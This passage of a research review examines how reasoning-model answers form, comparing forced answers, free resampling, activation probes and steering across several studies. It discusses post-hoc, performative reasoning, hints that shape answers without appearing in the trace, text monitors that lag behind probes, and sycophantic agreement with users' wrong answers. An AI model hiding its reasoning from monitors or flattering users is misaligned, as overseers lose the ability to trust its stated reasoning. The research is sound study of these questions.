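A forced answer is useful only if the model answers immediately. Koh, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *‹/think› Doesn't Stop Reasoning*, studied what happens when software inserts the marker that ends the reasoning section. Some models kept reasoning in the answer section and later produced the marker again themselves. With one method for choosing the stopping point, this happened in an average of 34% of QwQ-32B's responses across five question sets, but in less than 3% of Qwen3-14B's.

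For the 14-billion-parameter model used in the transplant experiment, the problem was more common when the reasoning was interrupted earlier. On mathematics problems, the marker reappeared in about 40% of responses when the software had removed at least 90% of the reasoning. It never reappeared when the model had ended its reasoning on its own. The extra reasoning had a median length of 4,674 tokens on one set of competition problems.

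An experimenter who inserts only the marker and reads the final answer may therefore record a free continuation as a forced answer, especially at early cuts. The answer would then seem available earlier than it was. Wang and Zhu mostly avoid this problem by starting the answer themselves and allowing at most 64 tokens, as do Scalena and colleagues.

### What in the prefix changes the answer?

Ballon, Verbeken and colleagues (2026), in *Probing the Trajectories of Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models*, tested whether forced answers improve because of the reasoning or just because there is more text. They took traces from five Qwen3 and GPT-OSS models answering 198 graduate-level science questions and about 12,000 questions from a harder version of the MMLU exam collection, and cut them at every tenth of their length. At each cut, they let the model produce one token and recorded the probability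 of each option letter.

On the science questions, accuracy rose from 31–42% without reasoning to 49–73% with the complete trace, depending on the model. Ballon and colleagues then replaced each prefix with one of three controls of the same length. The table shows how much a full-length text changed accuracy relative to no reasoning, across all models and both question sets.

| Text before the forced answer | Change in accuracy, percentage points |
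|---|---|
| Original trace | +18.1 to +33.1 |
| Random tokens | −3.9 to +4.2 |
| Trace from a different question | −18.4 to +3.0 |
| Original tokens in random order | +0.3 to +10.8 |

Length alone and text that merely looked like reasoning had almost no effect. The shuffled traces kept part of the benefit, perhaps because they still contained the correct option or the key terms. Most of the improvement required the original reasoning in its original order.

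The experiment also uncovered an error in reading the answers. Qwen3-8B's accuracy dropped between the 90% mark and the end of the trace. In 27% of its traces, the model had begun to format its answer in a box, which made the letter A more likely as the next token. A plot of the forced answers would make it look as if the model changed its conclusion at the last moment, when only the formatting had changed.

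### Rescuing another model's reasoning

Ballon and colleagues also passed prefixes from one model to another, usually a stronger one. They chose prefixes after which the first model's forced answer was wrong, and measured how often the second model answered correctly from the same text, which they call the rescue rate. The ranges cover the pairs of models.

| Questions and cut point | Immediate answer | Free continuation |
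|---|---|---|
| Science, 20% of the trace | 20.8–34.1% | 42.9–68.1% |
| Science, 80% of the trace | 16.4–24.6% | 25.5–50.3% |
| Exam, 20% of the trace | 13.9–29.5% | 46.4–69.4% |
| Exam, 80% of the trace | 9.2–23.9% | 21.2–45.4% |

In many cases, letting the model reason further roughly doubled the rescue rate. So a wrong forced answer often doesn't mean the prefix has fixed the outcome.

Rescue became less common at later cuts, and the second model repeated the first model's wrong answer more often. On the science questions, it did so in 15–33% of free continuations from the 20% mark and in 30–57% from the 80% mark. Longer wrong reasoning may be harder to recover from, but the later cut also has harder questions, because many answers that are wrong at 20% become correct by 80%. Comparing the same questions at both cuts, and measuring how often the second model solves them without any prefix,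 would separate the effect of question difficulty from that of the prefix.

### Abrupt and gradual curves

In single traces, forced answers usually change abruptly, while the transplanted traces of Macar and colleagues raised the rate of the hinted answer gradually. The two experiments differ in much more than the hint, so this contrast does not establish that hints influence reasoning in an unusually diffuse way.

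| | Transplanted hints | Forced answers |
|---|---|---|
| Study | Macar and colleagues | Scalena and colleagues |
| Questions | Multiple-choice exam questions | Mathematics, for the 4.6-fold figure |
| Traces | Ended in the hinted wrong answer | Gained confidence in the correct answer |
| Quantity | Share of continuations that end in the hinted answer | Probability of the answer if the model stops now |
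| Sampling error | Up to ±0.14 for a change between cuts | None |

Much of the contrast probably arises because the two methods measure different quantities. Suppose a model solves a calculation in 20 sentences. In sentence 5 it chooses a good method, which raises the share of free continuations that reach the right answer from 0.50 to 0.80. In sentence 12 it corrects a mistake, which raises the share to 0.95, and in sentence 18 it produces the result, which raises the share again. If the model is instead forced to answer after each sentence, its answers may be wrong until sentence 18 and correct from then on.

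There is also a limit on how much a predictable sentence can change the free curve. The present rate $p_k$ is an average over the possible next sentences, so if the model writes a certain kind of sentence with probability $q$, the average rate after such a sentence can be at most

$$p_{k+1} \leq \frac{p_k}{q}.$$

If 50% of free continuations reach a given answer, a calculation that the model has a 90% chance of writing next can raise that rate to at most 56%, because the current rate is already an average over the possible next sentences. Forced answers don't follow this averaging rule, so the same calculation can change a forced answer from wrong to right. This fits Bogdan and colleagues' finding that calculations matter most for forced answers, while plans and second thoughts matter most for free continuations.

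Transplant curves can still rise sharply under this limit. A hint may lead the model to write sentences that would be rare without it, and a sentence it would write only 5% of the time without the hint could raise the rate of the hinted answer from 5% to 100%. The gradual curves suggest that such sentences were uncommon in the chosen traces.

Wang and Zhu compared free continuations with forced answers from the same prefixes, though only without hints. The curve was nearly flat for free continuations and rose steeply for forced answers. Both curves are averages over many problems, so they don't show whether individual traces changed abruptly. But free continuation alone can't explain the gradual transplant curves, because it produced sudden changes in *Forking Paths*.

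Averaging can also turn abrupt changes into a gradual curve when the changes come at different places in different traces. This may be why Ballon and colleagues find that average accuracy rises steadily, while Scalena and colleagues find jumps in individual traces. Both studies use the same science questions and two of the same models. Averaging cannot fully explain the transplant result, since Macar and colleagues describe gradual rises in individual traces as well, although their sampling error could hide moderate jumps.

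The task matters too. In a mathematics problem, the model often cannot give the right number before calculating it. In a multiple-choice question, each recalled fact can make one option a little more plausible, and the hinted option already had an average rate of about 0.30 before the first sentence. *Forking Paths* supports the general point, because the share of responses with a sudden change ranged from 0% to 63% across tasks with the same model and method. But no one has compared the shapes of hinted curves across tasks.

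The effect of choosing different traces is also untested. Both selection rules guarantee some kind of rise, and neither study reports its curves under the other's rule.

An experiment that takes fairly little compute could narrow this down. Macar and colleagues already have the free curves for the transplanted traces, so an experimenter would only need to force an answer after every sentence, again with the hint removed. A trace of 30 sentences would take 31 forced answers, compared with 3,100 free continuations. If the forced answers jumped while the free curve rose gradually, the difference in what was measured would explain much of the contrast. If both rose gradually, the experimenter could repeat the comparison on unhinted traces from the same questions that ended in the same wrong answers. If those curves were also gradual, the questions or the choice of traces would be the more likely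 explanation, and if they were abrupt, the hint would be.

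## What the model's activations show

Free continuations and forced answers both measure what a model writes. Resampling alone cannot identify an internal decision, because two models could write the same text from every cut point even if only one had stored an answer early. Activations offer another kind of evidence, but they are easy to overinterpret.

### Two models with the same curve

Suppose two toy models answer the question about the temple-mound builders. Both write ten sentences, each stating a fact that supports option A (Mississippian), and then answer A.

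The early model computes answer A as soon as it has read the question, stores it and uses it to choose each fact. The gathering model stores no answer and instead keeps a running total as it recalls ten facts, in an order fixed by the wording of the question. It starts with a leaning towards B, Hohokam, worth four facts. A takes the lead with the fifth fact and finishes ahead by ten to four.

Every continuation from every cut ends in A, so both curves are flat at 1, and more samples would not separate them. Other measurements could:

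| Measurement after the third sentence | Early model | Gathering model |
|---|---|---|
| Free continuation | Always A | Always A |
| Forced answer | A | B, which leads by four to three |
| Probe trained to predict the final answer | A | Possibly A |
| Switching any stored answer from A to B | Later facts and the answer favour B | No change |

A probe might predict A for the gathering model too, because the question already determines which facts will follow. Forcing an answer distinguishes the toy models, but a real model might work out its answer only when forced, or the forcing phrase might distort that answer. The most direct test is to change the stored answer, because only the early model uses one.

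A contrary hint would not conclusively distinguish the two models. The early model might replace its stored answer after reading the professor's opinion, and the gathering model might give that opinion too little weight to change the total.

Resampling can show that a model has not yet committed to an answer. A transformer's state at the point where the trace is cut depends only on the tokens so far, so if that state had fixed the answer, nearly every continuation under the same prompt would end in it. If only 60% of continuations end in A, the model may lean towards A but has not committed to it. This argument fails when the partial trace is moved to a prompt without the hint, because the hint may have fixed the answer.

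### Three ways to read a partial trace

In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana and colleagues tried to predict the final answers of DeepSeek-R1, with 671 billion parameters, and GPT-OSS-120B from partial traces. They used a cleaned version of the MMLU exam questions and the harder GPQA-Diamond set of graduate-level science questions. They compared three methods:

- An attention probe takes the activations of all tokens so far and learns which of them to weight most. The researchers trained it on MMLU traces cut at random points and applied it to GPQA without retraining.
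- For a forced answer, they ended the reasoning, started the answer and recorded the probabilities of the four option letters.
- As a text monitor, Gemini 2.5 Flash read the partial trace and named the option the model seemed to be heading for, or gave "N/A".

Accuracy depended heavily on the probe's design. For R1 on MMLU, the attention probe was right 88% of the time, averaged over all positions in the trace, while a probe that read one token at a time was right 32% of the time. An attention probe trained on random labels was right 28% of the time, about chance, which suggests that the successful probe was not solving the questions itself.

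On MMLU, the probe and the forced answers were accurate from the beginning, and the monitor reached similar accuracy later. On GPQA, all three methods started near chance and improved at more similar rates. Forced answers need no training, so their low early accuracy on GPQA suggests that the probe's was not just a failure to transfer from MMLU.

Boppana and colleagues summarize this with the difference between the slopes of two accuracy curves, averaged over the trace:

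| Model and questions | Probe against monitor | Forced answer against monitor |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, MMLU | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS, MMLU | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| GPT-OSS, GPQA | 0.227 | 0.185 |

The 0.417 means that the monitor's accuracy rose much faster than the probe's, which was already high. It is not the share of its reasoning that R1 wrote after deciding. The measure also excludes any constant lead, so a probe that stayed 20 points ahead of the monitor throughout would score 0. On GPQA, the probe and the forced answers were somewhat ahead of the monitor.

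The monitor started late partly because the researchers told it not to solve the question and to answer "N/A" rather than guess early. The probe had no such restriction, and on MMLU it could often predict R1's answer while R1 was still processing the question. The gap therefore shows that the text had not yet indicated an answer, but a reader free to use the question might also have predicted R1's answer.

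On an MMLU question about what the term "New World Order" meant, the probe gave option B a probability above 90% from the first step, yet R1 went on to discuss all four options three times. On a question about Python, the probe initially predicted an answer that was right for Python 2. At step 38, R1 identified the question as being about Python 3, and the probe's prediction changed at about the same time.

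Stopping R1 when the probe's confidence reached 95% and using the probe's answer saved 68% of the tokens on MMLU while keeping 97% of the accuracy. So for most of these questions, the remaining text made little difference to whether the answer was right.

### Does backtracking reflect a change of answer?

Boppana and colleagues also had Gemini mark the steps where a model corrected itself, reconsidered or expressed a sudden realization. On MMLU, the probe was at least 90% confident throughout 215 of 522 R1 traces. Those traces contained 2.0 marked steps per 100 reasoning steps, compared with 4.5 in the others. For GPT-OSS, the rates were 5.3 and 9.6 per 100.

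According to the paper's abstract, these moments occur "almost exclusively" where the probe shows large shifts. But high-confidence traces still had about half as many, which supports only a weaker claim. Question difficulty could also explain the difference, since a hard question may both lower the probe's confidence and lead the model to reconsider more often.

If backtracking marked a change of answer, the probe's prediction should change nearby. The researchers looked for shifts of at least 20 percentage points within ten steps. For R1 on MMLU, reconsiderations were about twice as common after such a shift as in stretches without one, but this did not hold on GPQA. The results for GPT-OSS were also inconsistent, and the pattern changed with the window or threshold used. Backtracking therefore does not reliably mark a change of answer. Scalena and colleagues found the same with forced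 answers.

### Information the model may not use

A successful probe shows that the activations contain enough information to predict the answer. The model itself may make no use of that information.

In *Catching rationalization in the act*, Mirtaheri and Belkin trained probes on a model's activations to recover which option a hint had named, using only traces that never mentioned the hint. For Qwen3-8B on MMLU, with an expert's suggestion as the hint, the probes' accuracy was 99% at the start of the trace, close to the 25% expected by chance in the middle, and 95% at the end. Accuracy at the end was high even when the model had not followed the hint, so the activations contained the hinted option even when it was not the model's answer. At most, the model may have used the information to reject that option.

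The dip in the middle does not show that the hint had stopped affecting the model. These probes read one token at a time, and the R1 results show how much such a probe can miss. The hint also stayed in the prompt, so the model could still use it at any later token.

A probe can also recover the correct answer from a model's activations when the model's reasoning ends in a wrong one, according to earlier work cited in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026).

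### Changing the activations

Researchers have to change the information to find out whether a model uses it. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso first trained probes on the last token before the reasoning, using small chat models and tasks with two possible answers. They scored the probes by AUC, the chance that a probe scores a random "yes" case above a random "no" case. The AUC was above 0.9 on most tasks, but only 0.69 to 0.88 on logical deduction, where the models benefited most from reasoning.

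Pushing the activations along the probe's direction while the model wrote changed more answers than an equally strong push in an unrelated direction. In one case, the model supported its new answer by writing that Lionel Messi is a basketball player.

A strong unrelated push changed about half the answers, as random guessing between two options would, so a 50% change rate is not evidence of a stored answer. In a reasoning model, both kinds of push changed few answers. The experimenters pushed at every token of the response, so the results show that the direction can influence the answer, but not that the model's state before the trace normally determines it.

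Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, tried to remove the answer instead. If $h$ is the activation at one layer and $\hat d$ is the direction that makes the model more likely to output the answer's token, they replaced $h$ with

$$\tilde h = h - \alpha\,(h \cdot \hat d)\,\hat d.$$

They tried strengths of $\alpha$ = 1, 3, 5 and 10 at four layers, and reported the one that changed the answer's probability most. The largest effect was in a 32-billion-parameter model distilled from R1, where 55% of answers on a planning task with invented words changed from correct to incorrect or the reverse.

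The highest rate among the 48 combinations of model, task and layer was 55% (11 of 20 cases), with a 95% interval of roughly 34% to 74%. The same model and task gave 10%, 25% and 30% at the other three layers. On GPQA, no combination exceeded 10%.

"Removing" is also inaccurate for most of these interventions, because the formula removes the component along $\hat d$ only when $\alpha = 1$. At $\alpha = 10$, it leaves a component nine times as large as the original, pointing the opposite way. Some of the resulting text broke down into repeated fragments of the answer word, and one response kept its sentence structure but wrote "wumpu" for "wumpus". The intervention may have stopped the model from writing the word for its answer without changing which answer it had chosen. Shifting the activations by the same amount in an unrelated direction, as Cox and his co-authors did, would show how much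 of the effect was general damage.

Li and colleagues read the probability of the correct answer from activations, without changing them, across nine models and seven sets of questions. This signal and the text agreed on whether the model had reached the answer at only 61.9% of steps. Because the signal tracks only the correct answer, it cannot show when a model commits to a wrong one.

They also found that cutting a trace at a step after apparent commitment gave accuracy 7.8 percentage points higher than cutting it at a random step. This is weak evidence that the later text was unnecessary, because they identified such steps partly by a high, stable probability of the correct answer, and a model stopped there should do well.

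### A wrong answer that reasoning rarely changes

A model can be close to certain of a wrong answer before it writes anything. In *Committed Before Reasoning*, Jo (2026) told Qwen3-8B that a car wash is 100 metres away and asked whether to walk or drive there to wash a car. The right answer is to drive, because the car has to be there. In 210 runs under five system prompts, half of them with reasoning mode on, the model recommended walking 194 times, driving ten times, and neither six times.

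The model had nearly committed to walking before its first sentence, by the free-continuation criterion. Reasoning helped only a little, and nine of the ten correct answers came from runs in reasoning mode. Reasoning seemed to help much more in Jo's first set of runs, but a 1,024-token limit had cut off many traces before they reached an answer. The improvement disappeared when Jo raised the limit to 4,096.

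Jo then used an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Given activations from just before the answer, the oracle reported "walk" in 15 of 22 runs, compared with 4 of 23 usable readings from unrelated prompts. It also reported "walk" in five of the six runs that went on to recommend driving, so the model may have leaned towards walking until late in those runs.

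These readings come after any reasoning that preceded the answer. Before the model wrote anything, the oracle read "walk" in 6 of the 16 runs that ended in walking. By the one-sided test that Jo uses elsewhere, a difference from the baseline at least this large would arise by chance about 15% of the time. The main evidence for commitment before reasoning is therefore how often the model gave the same answer.

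Jo calls the activation results preliminary. They cover one question, one model and one layer, and the increase in "walk" readings as the trace approached the answer was not statistically significant. The oracle was very sensitive to wording. At the point where the model wrote "walk", the oracle's reading was correct in 2 of 16 cases when it was given an open question about the model's answer, and in 11 when it was asked "walk or drive?"

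### Reasoning that never reaches the text

Resampling can only cut and edit what a model writes, so the more a model works out in its activations alone, the less the method can show. Larger models seem to work out more this way on the same questions. Boppana and colleagues probed models of different sizes on MMLU. They could read the answer from the start of the trace in the full R1, but mostly in the second half in a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from it. The same limit applies to monitors that read traces. *Loss of Oversight*, by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, draws on 25 expert interviews to assess how oversight of AI systems is likely to change.

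If a model can answer a question without writing a reasoning trace, its curve starts close to its final value, and the commitment point falls before the first sentence. That result is correct but gives little information about how the model reached its answer. Testing the model without a trace shows in advance where this will happen. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Gemma 2 9B answered 87.4% of the anachronism questions correctly without reasoning and 87.8% with it. On logical deduction, its accuracy rose from 65.4% without reasoning to 89.6% with it, so cutting its traces there could reveal much more.

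A hint can also influence the model's answer while leaving little trace in the text, which keeps the transplant curve near the baseline. Such flat curves should become more common as models do more of their reasoning without writing it out.

Unwritten reasoning also makes it harder to attribute a change in the rate to a particular sentence. While writing a routine remark, a model may finish an unrelated calculation. Rerunning the prefix repeats that calculation, so the measured rate is still right, but the sentence's content did not cause the change. An experimenter can check this by replacing the sentence with filler of the same length. If the rate stays the same, the model did not need the content. This was probably a small problem for the models that Ballon and colleagues tested, because replacing the trace with random tokens hardly changed the accuracy of forced answers.

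### Measuring both at the same cut points

A joint experiment would take a probe reading and a hint effect from the same prefixes:

1. Sample unhinted traces, choose them without regard to their answers, and cut each at about ten points.
2. At each cut, use a probe trained on other questions to estimate the probability of each option.
3. From the same cut, sample continuations with no addition, with a neutral sentence, and with a hint towards an option the model does not favour.
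4. In further continuations, push the activations away from the answer the probe predicts, and use an equally strong push in an unrelated direction as a control.

The first three steps can give four combinations:

| Probe predicts an answer | Hint effect | Likely interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| No | Large | The answer is still open |
| Yes | Large | An answer is available, but the model can still change it |
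| No | Small | The model ignores the hint, follows a method that resists it, or stores the answer where the probe misses it |
| Yes | Small | Commitment, if the hint still works at earlier cuts and the push in step 4 changes the answer |

The probe's confidence and the baseline rate will usually rise together, so a correlation between the probe's confidence and the hint's effect doesn't show that the probe adds information. A better test compares cuts with the same baseline rate. Suppose 95% of unhinted continuations end in A at two similar cuts, but the probe gives A a probability of 0.9 at one and 0.3 at the other. If the hint changes fewer answers at the first cut, an answer already present in the activations seems to make the model less likely to follow the hint. If the hint changes equally many answers at both cuts, the probe adds nothing to what resampling already showed.

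With 50 continuations per condition and 2,500 tokens per continuation, the first three steps would take 3.75 million tokens per trace. The probe takes very little compute, so it can cover every sentence. For a fixed number of tokens, Bigelow and colleagues found that unsmoothed curves were more accurate with fewer cuts and more samples at each, although wide spacing misses sharp changes. *Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task* (2026) describes a model trained to estimate resampling results from a single trace. Such a model could help choose the cuts, but its estimates would need checking against real continuations.

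No published study appears to have run the whole experiment. Zur, Geiger and colleagues (2025) combined resampling with activations in *Are language models aware of the road not taken?*, but used no hint. For ten algebra questions, they trained probes on a 3-billion-parameter model's activations to predict how often continuations from each token would reach each answer. The average error was 0.11, where 0 is a perfect match, compared with 0.19 for probes that used another model's activations on the same text and 0.85 for always predicting the most common answer. The other model's activations therefore provided most of the information, and the model's own activations added a smaller amount.

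They also pushed the activations towards a chosen answer at different points. In their main example, this often worked until the model wrote the word "loss". After that, it almost never worked, and most unhinted continuations ended in "3% loss". This result resembles a falling hint effect and has the same weaknesses. After "loss", the model had less text left to write, and what it had already written contradicted the target answer, "3% profit".

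*Sycophantic Anchors* (Duszenko, 2026) came closer to the joint experiment by using a hint. In each conversation, a user suggested a wrong answer to a science question, often after describing a personal connection to the topic. Duszenko sampled 20 continuations after each sentence of the trace and trained probes on the activations at the same points. The study tested four models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters.

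Duszenko looked for sentences that lowered the rate of correct answers by at least 50 percentage points. At the end of the prompt, the probes were 55–68% accurate at predicting whether the model would agree with the user, where chance is 50%. At the end of one of these sentences, they were 73–78% accurate. Duszenko concludes that agreement builds up during the reasoning, but 68% is well above chance, so in some models part of the tendency to agree was probably present before the trace began. The later increase may also come from the wording, because a classifier using only word frequencies matched or beat the probe in two of the four models.

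Duszenko counts 1,462 of these sentences for one model, which is puzzlingly high. By definition, they occur only in traces that end in the user's answer, and there were 101 of those, so each would contain more than 14 such sentences on average. But a rate between 0 and 1 can fall by 0.5 at most twice unless it rises again in between. Either the rates rose and fell many times, or the count does not follow the definition.

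The user's suggestion also stayed in the prompt for every continuation the paper describes. The results therefore show how agreement develops while the hint is present, but not how much the hint still matters at each cut. Duszenko has released the conversations and continuations, so an experimenter could continue the same prefixes without the suggestion and compare the change in agreement with the probe readings.
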